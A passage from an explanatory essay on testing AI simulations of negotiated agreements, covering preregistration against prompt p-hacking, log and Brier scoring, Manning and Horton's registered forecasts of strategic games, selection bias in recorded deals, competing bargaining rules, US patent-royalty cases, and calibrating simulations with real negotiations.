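
Counting what real pairs choose is a fair test only if the designer has already committed to a forecast. Suppose 20 pairs of neighbours have each either replaced their fence or kept the old one, and a designer tries ten prompts that predict no better than a coin toss. Any one prompt has about a 6% chance of matching 14 or more of the 20 results, but if the prompts' guesses are independent, there is about a 45% chance that at least one of the ten will. A designer who reports only that prompt can then claim 70% accuracy for a simulation that does no better than chance.

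Preregistration prevents this by having researchers publicly commit to their predictions, methods and analysis before a study begins, usually by filing them with a registry that records the date. Psychologists took up the practice after many published findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites a large project in which 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results but only 36% of the repeats did.

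Researchers who register a simulation's forecasts before the neighbours bargain have to fix the prompt, the model and the measure of success by then. The model also can't have memorised the result, because there isn't one yet.

### Thousands of ways to run one test

Researchers who experiment on people also have many choices to make, but each new attempt takes time and money. With a language model, another attempt takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro compared 2,430 versions of one test of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. The versions differed in things like the model, the prompt and the treatment of outliers, and their results ran from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked versions to show that language models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor, or that their estimates move away from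 the number.

Vaccaro therefore proposes a template for registering such experiments. In it, researchers give the exact model version, the full wording of every prompt, the settings, the rule for refused or garbled answers, and the main measure. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand.

A forecast of an agreement also needs a definition of a match. If the simulation predicts design Q and the neighbours build Q with a cheaper gate, someone has to decide whether that counts as Q, preferably without knowing the forecast. Such decisions can affect many cases. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had language models write 14,103 forecasting questions from the registered plans of 39 economics papers. Only 5,307 could be paired with a reported result, and 1,459 remained in the main analysis. Vivalt hid the forecasts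 from the reviews that decided which pairs matched, so nobody could drop a question because the forecast had missed.

Private registration is weaker than public registration. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, a 2026 study of networks of language models, "pre-registered" means that the researchers saved a prediction in their own project files, with the time and a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file). The hash shows that nobody has edited the prediction since, but a private record can't stop someone from saving ten predictions and revealing only the one that came true. A public registry makes that harder because readers can search it for the other predictions.

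### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out a gap in ordinary preregistration. Preregistration works because the data don't exist when researchers commit to a plan, but a released model can produce its data at any time. A researcher can try prompts until the model gives the desired answer, register that prompt, then run it again and present the rerun as confirmation.

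Their remedy is to register the whole procedure along with a list of eligible future models, and then run it on the first of those models to come out. They tested this on two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none, and the other was how often the second of two consecutive food diaries had fewer calories, which was about half the time. When any of their 11 set-ups produced a false effect on one model, the effect disappeared on the next model released in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries. They also registered a test on a model that had not yet been released. Of the seven set-ups that had produced false effects on the previous model, six did not produce them on Grok 4.20, the first eligible release.

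So roughly a quarter of the tuned results survived a change of model. If real people will test a simulation, its designer doesn't need to register a forecast for the next model, because even months of tuning won't reveal how the neighbours will bargain. Registering is more useful when nobody will ever bargain. A council could keep rewording its prompt until the simulated residents of 2200 accepted the reservoir. Registering a forecast for the next model would often expose that, but it wouldn't show what the real residents would accept.

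Registering a forecast before the negotiation takes place also ensures that the model hasn't memorised the result, so nobody has to search for earlier reports of it. Vivalt dealt with memorisation by using only papers whose results first appeared after each model's training cutoff. But those results were already public when the models made their forecasts, so readers have to trust the cutoff dates and Vivalt's search for earlier talks and abstracts. The search was worthwhile, because the models did recall some results from papers that it had excluded.

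### Scoring a forecast

The registration should also fix how to score the forecasts. One option is the Brier score, which adds up squared errors. Another is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Scores closer to zero are better.

Suppose a simulation gives the neighbours a 50% chance of choosing Q, 20% of choosing R, 10% of choosing P and 20% of reaching no deal. A uniform guess gives each outcome 25%.

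| What happens | Simulation's log score | Uniform guess's log score | Simulation's probability ÷ uniform probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | −0.69 | −1.39 | 2.0 |
| R | −1.61 | −1.39 | 0.8 |
| P | −2.30 | −1.39 | 0.4 |
| No deal | −1.61 | −1.39 | 0.8 |

If ten such pairs bargain and five choose Q, two choose R, one chooses P and two give up, the simulation averages −1.22 and the uniform guess −1.39. The difference before rounding is 0.166, and e^0.166 is 1.18, so the simulation typically gave the actual outcome 1.18 times as much probability as the uniform guess did. This advantage looks small even though the simulation had the proportions exactly right. Nobody could have done better without knowing something that distinguished one pair from another.

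A forecaster who gives no probability to an outcome that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity, however good their other forecasts were. Forecasters therefore normally give every option at least a little probability.

A uniform guess is easy to beat, so when people are dividing something, an equal split is usually a better baseline. In the house negotiations that Shah and colleagues studied, the median human price split the gains equally, so predicting an equal split would have come closer than any of their four language models. If 14 of 20 pairs share the cost of a fence equally, a simulation that always predicts equal sharing gets 14 right, but the equal-split rule gets the same 14 right without a simulation.

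Researchers should register the simple rule alongside the simulation, so that they can't choose a weaker one later. Expert opinion isn't necessarily harder to beat than a simple rule. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that behavioural scientists' predictions were consistently no better than those of simple rules and models, and often worse. But GPT-6 Astra, the most recent model in Vivalt's tests, did beat a simple rule. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect found in the other papers.

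### Strategic games nobody had played

Manning and Horton registered forecasts of human behaviour on a large scale. They started from a "seed" game that already had human results. In it, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 extra.

The obvious request is 20. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Economists call this level-*k* reasoning, where *k* is the number of steps a player thinks ahead. Of 108 students who played the game in an earlier study, 62% asked for 17 or 18, which suggests they thought two or three steps ahead. GPT-4o, the model that Manning and Horton used, asked for 19 in 87% of 1,000 attempts.

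To get more human-like variety, they wrote ten prompts based on the theory, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker." They then calculated the mixture of prompts that best reproduced the students' choices. The quoted prompt received 47% of the weight, and a prompt ranging from zero to five steps received 34%.

They measured the fit with KL divergence, the gap between a forecast's average log score and that of a forecast with exactly the right proportions, so zero is perfect. The mixture reduced the divergence from 2.7 to 0.3, but it had been fitted to those same students. They then tried it on two variants of the game. In one, any request below 20 pays 17, so players who think further ahead give up no extra money. In the other, asking for 20 also wins the bonus against a request for 11. The divergence fell from 0.93 to 0.15 in the first and from 0.95 to 0.28 in the second.

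The variants exposed prompts that had fitted the seed game for the wrong reasons. Manning and Horton repeated the procedure with agents told to always pick a particular number. The best mixture of these agents matched the students perfectly on the seed game, but did worse than GPT-4o with no extra instructions on both variants. Mixtures of historical figures and personality types failed too. A designer who fits a simulated negotiation to one set of human deals runs the same risk, and should test the simulation on a different kind of deal before registering a forecast.

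They then tested the agents on four new games, with choices from 1 to 10 or 1 to 7. They registered the design, had the agents play, and only then collected choices from 955 people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. The theory-based mixture reduced the divergence by 53% to 73% compared with unmodified GPT-4o. In two of the games, it also predicted the new players' choices better than the students' results did.

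For the largest test, they listed the ways such a game can vary: the lowest and highest numbers allowed, the basic payment, the size of the bonus, the rule for winning it, and the gap between choices that some rules require. Combining these gave 883,320 different games. In one, each player chooses a number from 5 to 14 and receives that many points minus two. Both get 10 extra points if their numbers differ by exactly six. Some games reward cooperation and others make the players compete.

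Manning and Horton drew 1,500 games at random and recruited 4,500 people to play one each, about three per game. They had built the agents months earlier, and they registered all the agents' choices before any of these people played. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained.

The table compares the agents with five alternatives. Each figure is how many times more probability the agents gave to people's actual choices than the alternative did, averaged through the log score as in the fence example.

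| Alternative | Agents' advantage |
|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-4o | 1.54 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1.48 |
| Equilibrium | 1.38 |
| Uniform guess | 1.22 |
| One option picked at random | 4.21 |

The cognitive hierarchy is an established model in which some players choose at random and the others respond to a mixture of players who think fewer steps ahead. One of the games had 10,051 symmetric equilibria, so the researchers needed another rule to choose one for the equilibrium forecast.

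The agents beat every alternative, by margins that chance can't explain. But the uniform guess did better than the three more sophisticated alternatives. Dividing the table's figures shows that it gave people's choices about 1.26 times as much probability as unmodified GPT-4o did, 1.21 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy and 1.13 times as much as equilibrium. The headline figure of 1.54 is therefore high in large part because it compares the agents with unmodified GPT-4o, which predicted poorly. The agents' 1.22 against the uniform guess is more informative. That could still be a large part of the possible improvement, since even perfect proportions gained only 1.18 in the fence example, but three players per game are too few to tell.

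The registration also shows which comparisons were planned. Manning and Horton say they added the cognitive hierarchy later, after readers suggested it. They also had to adjust the equilibrium forecasts, because many gave zero probability to options that people chose. They assumed that players choose at random 20% of the time, and made the same adjustment to both sets of GPT-4o forecasts. The agents' forecasts were still more accurate with this figure set to 5%, 10% or 30%.

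### What a random draw can support

Manning and Horton can draw conclusions about all 883,320 games, even though nobody had played most of them, because every game had a known chance of selection. The selected games therefore differ from the rest only by luck, and luck matters less as the sample grows. A pollster can estimate the views of millions from 1,500 randomly chosen voters for the same reason. The games don't need to be alike, because the margin of error widens if the agents do well in some and badly in others.

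For *n* randomly drawn games with *m* players each, the variance of the agents' average advantage is

(B + W/m) / n

B is how much the true advantage varies from game to game, and W is the variance between players of the same game. Adding players to each game reduces only W/m, while adding games reduces the error from both B and W/m. The same applies to disputes and the negotiations held in each. If a researcher can run 60 negotiations, B is 0.04 and W is 0.12, holding one negotiation in each of 60 disputes gives a standard error of about 0.052. Holding three in each of 20 disputes gives 0.063, so it is better to spread the negotiations across more disputes.

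The claim depends on the games having been drawn as described, but a mistake in removing duplicates made the sample non-uniform. Manning and Horton call the deviation minor, but the probabilities they report imply that seven of the eleven bonus rules, which cover about 30% of the games, supplied about 60% of the sample. The 1.54 is strictly an average for that mix of games. When Manning and Horton checked each bonus rule separately, the agents beat unmodified GPT-4o under all eleven and the uniform guess under seven. The agents did not do significantly worse than any alternative under any rule.

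The random draw supports conclusions only about games on the list, which includes no games with three players and none in which the players can talk. Nobody in the experiment made an offer or had to reach a deal, so the result is about separate choices by Prolific workers. Manning and Horton expect their approach to work for other strategic games, and it may, but that is an extrapolation without a margin of error.

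### Asking people to forecast first

Researchers should also compare a simulation's accuracy with that of people's forecasts. Economists can collect forecasts on the Social Science Prediction Platform, where they describe a study and ask for predictions before the results are in. The *Journal of Development Economics* encourages authors to use the platform when the journal has accepted their study before the results are known.

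In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed the platform's first 100 projects, which attracted 53,298 forecasts. For the 66 projects with results, forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast was still quite predictive. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, though expertise in the particular field didn't help. More confident forecasters were less accurate.

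Averaging forecasts makes them much more accurate. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academic experts and others to forecast how 15 incentives and psychological nudges would affect people's effort at a task. The experts' average forecast beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Beating one mediator's guess is therefore a fairly easy test for a simulation, and beating the average of several dozen guesses would be a harder one.

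A language model has matched experts' combined forecasts in at least one experiment. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, compared models with 119 experts on a large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecast and actual effects was 0.87 for the experts' combined forecasts, 0.89 for GPT-4 and only 0.07 for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Developers have long since replaced both models, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but the difference between them is a reason to register the exact model version.

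These forecasts mostly concern how a treatment changes an average. A few projects on the platform come closer to agreements. One was about where firms in Pakistan struggle with search and negotiation when they apply for loans. In another, *Group Decision Making and Machine Learning* (Davenport and Winet, 2026), groups of four solve puzzles under time pressure. Forecasters predicted how well two statistical models would explain the groups' performance, one using the members' psychological and demographic traits and the other also using features of their recorded discussions. These registered forecasts are about real groups that deliberate, but they concern how well the groups perform, whereas a forecast of an agreement would have to predict what they decide.

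### Twenty disputes from a list of 400

The same design could test simulated agreements directly. Suppose a city's mediation service has a waiting list of 400 fence disputes. The researcher runs the simulation on all 400 and registers the forecasts, the equal-split rule and the definition of a match. After that, a lottery picks 20 disputes, so the researcher can't take extra care over those. The 20 pairs meet and bargain, and someone who hasn't seen the forecasts records what they agree on.

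If the simulation matches 14 of the 20 results, its observed success rate *p* is 70%. For results that don't all go the same way, the 95% Wilson interval that Andric used is

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where *n* is 20 and *z* is 1.96. It runs from about 48% to 85%. The simulation might be right about most of the 400 disputes or slightly fewer than half of them. With 70 matches in 100 disputes, the interval would narrow to between 60% and 78%.

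Twenty disputes may also be too few to show that the simulation beats the simple rule. Suppose the equal-split rule matches 11. Because both forecasts cover the same disputes, only the disputes where one forecast was right and the other wrong help compare them. Say the simulation alone was right in five and the rule alone in two. A fair coin tossed seven times lands heads at least five times 23% of the time, so luck could easily explain the difference. If the same proportions held in 200 disputes, the split would be 50 to 20, which luck would almost never produce.

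Some neighbours will refuse to meet, and they seem less likely to agree than those who do meet. If the researcher has to draw 26 disputes to get 20 meetings, 14 matches could mean the simulation was right about anywhere from 54% of the 26, if it was wrong about all six missing pairs, to 77%, if it was right about them all. Luck in the draw adds further uncertainty. The researcher should register in advance how refusals will be counted, because replacing those pairs with more willing ones would limit the test to people who like to negotiate.

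The two neighbours who stayed at home all summer aren't on the mediation service's list, since neither ever complained. To include people like them, the researcher would have to list every pair of adjoining gardens with an old fence, draw some at random, and persuade people with no quarrel to bargain.

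## Why might a match with actual agreements fail to validate a simulation?

Suppose the city's lottery of fence disputes goes well, and the simulation correctly forecasts 90 of 100 negotiations. That is strong evidence that it can forecast other disputes on the same list. It is weaker evidence about the two neighbours who stayed at home, for four reasons:

- Real deals may be the wrong target, because they reflect power, bluffing, ignorance and deadlines that the hypothetical agreement leaves out.
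- People who make deals may differ from people who don't.
- Several bargaining rules may fit the same deals and disagree about the next one.
- The simulation may be getting its answers from a habit that will fail elsewhere.

### Deals that depend on a mistake

Real neighbours bargain without the idealising conditions that Levine and colleagues assume, which rule out manipulation and coercion as well as ignorance and haste.

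Suppose the second neighbour thinks the old fence is sound, although it will fall down in the next storm. He overvalues keeping it by two points, so his gains from P, Q and R look like 0, 1 and 2 instead of 2, 3 and 4. If the first neighbour believes him, the Nash products are 0, 7 and 8, and they choose R. If both had known the fence's true condition, they would have chosen Q, as in the original example. Q is therefore the correct hypothetical agreement under full information, if people follow the Nash product. But a simulation of that agreement would fail a test against the real deal if it returned Q and pass if it returned R.

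This argument doesn't apply if the designer only claims to predict what these neighbours, as they are, would do. The simulation must then take the neighbour's mistake about the fence into account, and R is the right answer.

Real agreements are still useful evidence about what people would agree to under idealised conditions, because they depend on what people want as well as on what they know. If a simulation can't predict the deal that neighbours make when they are mistaken about the fence, there is little reason to trust its prediction of the deal they would make without the mistake. The simulation should get both right, but a match with real deals tests only the first prediction.

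A match with actual agreements gives the least support to a claim that the terms are justified to each person. A despot and a servant who move a table together may settle on the same terms every time, but the servant could still reasonably reject them.

### Which disputes leave a record

Lawyers have a similar problem with court records. Most lawsuits settle, so verdicts come from an unusual minority of disputes. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (George Priest and Benjamin Klein, 1984) explains which disputes reach a verdict.

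Say a plaintiff is suing for $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $15,000 more than settling. The plaintiff should accept any offer above the award it expects minus $15,000, and the defendant should pay anything up to the award it expects plus $15,000. So they go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of the chance of winning is more than 30 percentage points higher than the defendant's. When one side clearly has the better case, both lawyers can usually see it, so their estimates are close. Large disagreements are more likely when the case could go either way.

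In a hypothetical set of 1,000 disputes, 800 clearly favour the plaintiff, 100 clearly favour the defendant and 100 are close. If all the clear ones settle and 40 of the close ones go to trial, plaintiffs will win about 20 of the 40. Plaintiffs are in the right in about 85% of all 1,000 disputes, but anyone who looks only at verdicts will think the figure is about 50%.

Records of actual agreements probably over-represent easy cases, because people rarely bargain unless they expect the talks to be worth the trouble. People mostly want a simulated agreement for the other cases, where someone is absent, the gains are small or the parties can't stand each other. A simulation that matches the records may therefore still be wrong in the cases where people want to use it.

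A record shaped by selection can still be useful. Priest and Klein's prediction that plaintiffs win about half of all trials depends on assumptions, such as both sides having the same amount at stake. Klerman and Lee (2014) argue in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* that verdicts can still be informative because the selection is only partial.

Researchers can also correct for differences that they have measured. In *External Validity* (2014), Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when a result from one population applies to another. The researcher draws a diagram of what causes what, marks where the two populations differ, and derives which of those differences require an adjustment. The simplest adjustment is

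P\*(y | do(t)) = Σ P(y | do(t), z) × P\*(z)

Here *y* is an agreement, do(t) means that someone gets the pair to bargain, and *z* is the type of pair. P refers to the pairs in the test and P\* to the pairs of interest. The sum is over all types.

Suppose 100 pairs bargain. Of the 80 friendly pairs, 72 agree (90%), and of the 20 hostile pairs, 8 agree (40%). A simulation that always predicts an agreement is right 80% of the time. But if only a fifth of the pairs that didn't bargain are friendly, and each type would agree at the same rate as before, the simulation's expected accuracy for them is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 50%. The researcher doesn't have to adjust for differences that don't affect whether people agree, such as house numbers.

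The correction assumes that hostile pairs who stayed at home would have bargained like hostile pairs who met, but they may not have. Some hostile pairs meet only because a fence has collapsed and the dog keeps escaping, and pairs without that problem might agree in far fewer than 40% of cases. Including the state of the fence in *z* would fix this, but only if the researcher had recorded it. The assumption is easiest to defend for what Hullman and colleagues call "near generalization", where only details change, such as the number of rounds in a game. The formula can't help with the residents of 2200, because it needs results from some pairs of every relevant type.

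### Four rules that fit the same deals

Suppose 100 pairs of people each choose between three options, worth (5,5), (7,2) and (2,7) to each person respectively, and every pair chooses (5,5). They might be maximising the total, which is 10 for (5,5) and 9 for the others. They might instead be maximising the Nash product, which is 25 against 14, or the smaller gain, which is 5 against 2. All three rules lead to (5,5), so the 100 deals are no evidence for one rule over another.

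Levine and colleagues mention another solution, which equalises the ratio of each person's gain to the most that person could gain from any option. With only a few options, these ratios can rarely be exactly equal, so one way to apply the idea is to choose the option whose lower ratio is highest. In this example, that is also (5,5).

Other sets of options separate the rules:

| Rule | (5,5), (7,2), (2,7) | P (9,2), Q (7,3), R (4,4) | (10,4), (6,6), (2,8) |
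|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | (5,5) | P | (10,4) |
| Largest Nash product | (5,5) | Q | (10,4) |
| Highest lower ratio | (5,5) | Q | (6,6) |
| Largest smaller gain | (5,5) | R | (6,6) |

The fence designs distinguish the total, the product and the smaller gain, but they don't distinguish the product from the ratios. Q does best on both, since it gives the neighbours 78% and 75% of the most they could get. The last column does distinguish them, because (10,4) has a product of 40 and (6,6) has a product of only 36, but (6,6) does better on the ratios. It gives the two people 60% and 75% of the most they could get, while (10,4) gives the second person only 50%.

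A few well-chosen cases are better evidence than many uninformative ones, even though real people don't follow any rule perfectly. Suppose that people follow their rule, whichever it is, 80% of the time and choose each of the other two options 10% of the time. A researcher initially considers the total, the product and the smaller gain equally likely to be the rule. One pair choosing Q raises the probability of the product rule from 33% to 80%, and a second raises it to 97%. A thousand more pairs choosing (5,5) would not change that probability.

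A designer who can adjust the rule has even more freedom. Economists sometimes give the parties different bargaining power by maximising

Δu₁(x)^a × Δu₂(x)^(1−a)

where *a* is the first neighbour's share of the power. An equal share gives the ordinary Nash solution. With the fence designs, the formula leads to R when *a* is below about 0.34, to Q when it is between 0.34 and 0.62, and to P when it is higher. If the designer chooses *a* after seeing the deal, the formula will fit any of the three designs, so the fit is no evidence for it.

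None of this matters when the rules agree about the case of interest. If the two neighbours' own options were worth (5,5), (7,2) and (2,7), the rules would all select (5,5), so there would be no need to know which one the neighbours follow. It therefore makes sense to work out what each plausible rule implies for the target case before testing. If the answers differ, the test should include cases where the rules disagree.

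### Right answers from a habit

In the house negotiations that Shah and colleagues studied, the asking price was $240,000 and people typically split the gains equally, at $230,000. A program that takes $10,000 off every asking price would match that result exactly without using either side's private value.

Lowering both private values by $10,000 without changing the asking price would reveal the program's flaw. An equal split would then be $220,000, but the program would still return $230,000, which is $5,000 more than the house is worth to the buyer. The simulation that always predicts an agreement has the same weakness. It is usually right where most pairs agree, but it can't identify the pairs that won't.

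When asked to explain its answer, a language model can write a sensible paragraph about fairness whether or not fairness affected that answer. Some researchers still treat a model's stated reasons as support for a simulation, according to Hullman and colleagues, including in experiments where one player must decide whether to trust another. Binz and colleagues used a better test. They built a separate model that follows the strategy described in a language model's explanation, then measured how well it predicted people's choices.

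A match can also occur because people copied the simulation. If the city's mediators start showing its forecasts to both sides as a suggested compromise, more of the forecasts will come true. Those matches wouldn't show what the neighbours would have agreed to without seeing the forecasts.

A habit becomes a problem when the simulation is used under new conditions, which is the usual reason for wanting a hypothetical agreement. Someone who only wants to forecast next month's house sales can use any rule that works, as long as asking prices keep the same relation to what buyers and sellers will accept.

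### A patent licence that nobody negotiated

American courts have decades of experience with these difficulties. A company that uses a patented invention without permission generally owes the patent owner at least a reasonable royalty. To set the amount, courts often ask what the two would have agreed to if they had successfully negotiated a licence just before the infringement began.

The standard checklist comes from District Judge Tenney (1970), in *Georgia-Pacific Corporation v. United States Plywood Corporation*. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Georgia-Pacific Factors* (2000) summarizes its 15 items, which include royalties already received for the patent, rates paid for comparable patents, the commercial relationship between the parties, the product's profitability and its advantages over older methods. Item 14 is expert opinion. Item 15 is the hypothetical negotiation itself, so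 the list is a guide to relevant evidence rather than a formula for combining it.

The hypothetical negotiation differs from a real one in ways that affect the price. Courts assume that it succeeded, although some rivals would never have agreed. They also assume that the patent is valid and that the company infringed it, whereas a real buyer usually can't be sure of either. A company that would pay $10 per product for a patent it knew was valid might pay only about $5 if it thought there was a 50% chance that a court would strike the patent down. A simulation that reproduced the real $5 deal would therefore get the hypothetical price wrong.

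The real agreements available for comparison are also a selected sample, and may have been made in circumstances unlike those being simulated. United States Plywood had licensed the same patented invention to other mills, but the trial judge found the circumstances so different that those licences were irrelevant, according to the appeal opinion on the legal database vLex.

For years, expert witnesses in patent cases often started by assigning 25% of the infringing product's value to the patent's owner and 75% to the company that used the patent. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, rejected this rule in *Uniloc v. Microsoft* (2011). It objected that the rule would start from the same split whether a tiny company was licensing twelve pioneering hard-drive patents to IBM or Kodak and Fuji were negotiating over a small improvement to film. Nothing connected the 25% to Uniloc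 and Microsoft. Uniloc's expert defended the rule as widely accepted, but he had recommended it only once outside litigation, for a power tool.

The court also refused to allow the rule as a starting point, because adjusting an arbitrary number doesn't justify it. The same objection applies to a simulation that starts from a habitual equal split and adjusts it slightly to fit the story in the prompt.

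Uniloc's expert checked his royalty of about $565 million against the $19.28 billion that Microsoft had earned from the products. The royalty was 2.9% of revenue, and he thought software royalties were usually above 10%. The Federal Circuit rejected this check too. The patent covered a feature that deters unauthorised copying, and nobody claimed that customers bought Office or Windows for that feature, so the royalty should not have been compared with total revenue.

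An estimate based on the Nash solution was also rejected three years later. In *Virnetx, Inc. v. Cisco Systems, Inc*, Chief Judge Prost (2014) considered a $368 million award against Apple. VirnetX's expert had estimated Apple's extra profit from the patented technology and assumed, citing Nash, that the two companies would split it equally. He then changed the split to 45/55 because Apple had more bargaining power. The court ruled this out because he hadn't shown that Nash's premises applied to the two companies. Prost wrote that the theorem "asserts nothing about what situations in the real world fit those premises." She also called his reasons for changing the split thin.

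The split that the theorem predicts depends on the premises about the parties. Suppose two companies share a profit *S*, each values every extra dollar equally, and neither has another deal available. If the patent's owner gets *s*, the product of their utilities is *s*(*S* − *s*), which is largest when *s* is half of *S*. But if the owner is a small firm that badly wants a secure income, and its utility is the square root of the money it gets, the product becomes √*s* × (*S* − *s*), which is largest when the owner gets a third. The same theorem now gives the owner 33% instead of 50%, because the premise about its utility has changed.

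Yet the court let the same expert rely on six imperfect licences for a separate estimate, a royalty of 1%. Two were older than the patents. Three dated from 2012, when VirnetX was in a stronger position than in 2009, the date of the imagined negotiation. The last covered 68 patents rather than the four at issue in that negotiation, at a rate of just 0.24%. Prost explained that comparison licences don't have to come from identical circumstances, but that experts must account for the differences. Four of the six involved the patents in the case and the others involved related technology, and the jury had heard about every difference that Apple complained of. (The court threw out the award anyway, partly because the calculation had started from the price of whole iPhones and other devices.)

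The most recent major ruling, the Federal Circuit's decision in *EcoFactor v. Google* (attached to EcoFactor's Supreme Court petition; EcoFactor, 2025), is about what a past deal is evidence of. EcoFactor had sued Google over its Nest thermostats and won $20 million. EcoFactor's expert had testified that three other companies, Daikin, Schneider and Johnson, had agreed to pay a certain rate per thermostat ($X in the published opinion), and that Google would have agreed to the same rate.

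But the three licensees had each paid a lump sum. The rate appeared only in an opening clause of each licence, as the rate EcoFactor believed was reasonable. Schneider's clause added that Schneider was not agreeing that the rate was reasonable, and two of the licences stated that the payment was not based on sales. EcoFactor's chief executive testified that the sums came from multiplying $X by past and expected sales, but nobody at EcoFactor had seen the sales figures. A lump sum of $1 million could be $2 on each of 500,000 thermostats, $10 on each of 100,000, or the price of ending a lawsuit.

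The eight-judge majority held that the licences were evidence of what EcoFactor would have accepted, but not that the other companies had agreed to the rate, and ordered a new trial on damages. Two judges dissented in part. They thought a jury could reasonably have read the evidence differently, and pointed to an email in which Johnson seemed to accept the rate. In October 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear EcoFactor's appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Keeps Win Over $20 Million Patent Case as Justices Pass* (2025).

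If two real neighbours built design Q, they both accepted Q, but they may not have agreed on a principle, such as sharing costs in proportion to benefits, even if one of them wrote in an email that they had. A simulation's designer who assumes they agreed on the principle makes the same mistake as EcoFactor's expert.

Courts are a better model for comparing agreements than for judging accuracy. They require someone to explain how each past deal differs from the hypothetical one and why it is still relevant, which few tests of simulations do. They also accept that the evidence may support a range of reasonable royalties instead of a single figure. But judges never find out what the companies would have agreed to, so the cases can't show that a careful reconstruction is more accurate than a careless one.

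### Changing the conditions

Laboratory researchers, unlike judges, can change one condition of a bargain and see how the outcome changes. They can then change the same condition in the simulation and check whether its results change in the same way as people's. Economists have already run such experiments with people, on information, power and time.

In *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (1982), Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had pairs divide lottery tickets that determined each player's chance of winning a prize. One player's prize was $20 and the other's was $5. The Nash solution is an equal split of the tickets, whatever the prizes are worth. When the player with the $5 prize didn't know about the $20 prize, agreements tended to be close to an equal split. When that player knew, many pairs moved towards an 80/20 split in favour of the player with the smaller prize, which makes both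 players' expected winnings $4. A simulation that always divides the tickets equally would match the agreements well in the first condition and poorly in the second.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) varied bargaining power in *An Outside Option Experiment*. Suppose two people are dividing $10 and one of them can leave and collect $4 elsewhere. If gains are measured from the outside option, they should split the remaining $6 equally, so the person who can leave gets $7. But a threat to leave for $4 isn't credible when an equal split already pays $5, so the outside option might make no difference. The experiment favoured the second prediction, that outside options matter only when someone would do better by leaving. This is a problem for any simulation that automatically measures gains from the outside option.

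Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) found in *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* that a large share of agreements came in the final seconds before the deadline. If simulated bargainers settle on their second turn no matter how long they have, they are probably not responding to the deadline as people do.

A test of a simulation would compare the size of the change as well as its direction. Suppose 50 pairs of neighbours bargain over the fence with a tight deadline, and another 50 with plenty of time. These invented figures show how often each group chooses P:

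| | Tight deadline | Plenty of time | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pairs | 60% | 20% | −40 points |
| Simulation A | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Simulation B | 50% | 15% | −35 points |

Simulation A matches the real results under the tight deadline perfectly, so a test with only that deadline would favour it. But the 95% interval for the real change is a fall of between about 22 and 58 points, which includes only Simulation B's change. Simulation B is therefore the better choice for working out what people would agree to with unlimited time.

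Researchers can only approach unlimited time or perfect information in steps, for example by allowing ten minutes, an hour and a week. If people's agreements stop changing after an hour, more time probably wouldn't change them. If they are still changing after a week, researchers can only guess what people would agree to with unlimited time. Conditions may also interact. Extra time might help two well-informed neighbours find a compromise, but let two misinformed ones become more entrenched. Researchers should therefore have some pairs bargain with several conditions changed at once, especially because language models have predicted interactions poorly in other experiments.

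Running Shah and colleagues' six altered versions of the house negotiation with human buyers and sellers would be a cheap way to begin.

### When a mismatch counts against a simulation

If real agreements can be the wrong target, a designer can excuse every failure. When the simulation predicts Q and the neighbours choose R, the designer can reply that they would have chosen Q if they had been better informed. Sometimes this will be true, as it was for the neighbours who were mistaken about the fence. But the claim is untestable if the designer can make it after every mismatch.

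Some simulations predict what people as they are would agree to. A mismatch counts against such a simulation if the test pairs bargained under the conditions it assumed and the gap is larger than the ordinary variation between groups of people.

If the designer attributes a mismatch to idealised conditions, she should have to say before further testing which difference in conditions explains it and how the actual deals will change once that difference is removed. Suppose she registers the prediction that neighbours will switch from R to Q once they know the state of the fence. The researcher can then show new pairs of neighbours a surveyor's report before they bargain. If they choose Q, the original mismatch wasn't a fault in the simulation. If they choose R, it was a fault, or at least her explanation for it was wrong.

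Some mismatches count against a simulation even under idealised conditions. One example is a simulated buyer who pays $230,000 for a house worth $225,000 to him, since more information would only make him more certain to refuse. Another is a deal that leaves either neighbour worse off than keeping the old fence, since an agreement for mutual benefit can't do that.

If the claim is that the terms are justified, people's refusal to accept them doesn't disprove it, because a despot may refuse fair terms. But the reasons given for the terms can still be factually wrong. If a simulation justifies a tall fence between two neighbours on the ground that one of them values his privacy, and he says he would rather have a fence low enough to chat over, the justification fails whether or not the two would have built the tall one.

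## Can holding some of the negotiations for real correct the rest?

A simulation that predicts too many agreements can still be useful if someone measures how far off it is. The designer simulates every dispute, has the parties to a few randomly chosen disputes bargain for real, works out the average error in those few, and subtracts it from the simulated result for the rest. Survey statisticians have long used this form of statistical calibration under the name "difference estimator", and *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to predictions from any machine-learning system.

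### Subtracting the average error

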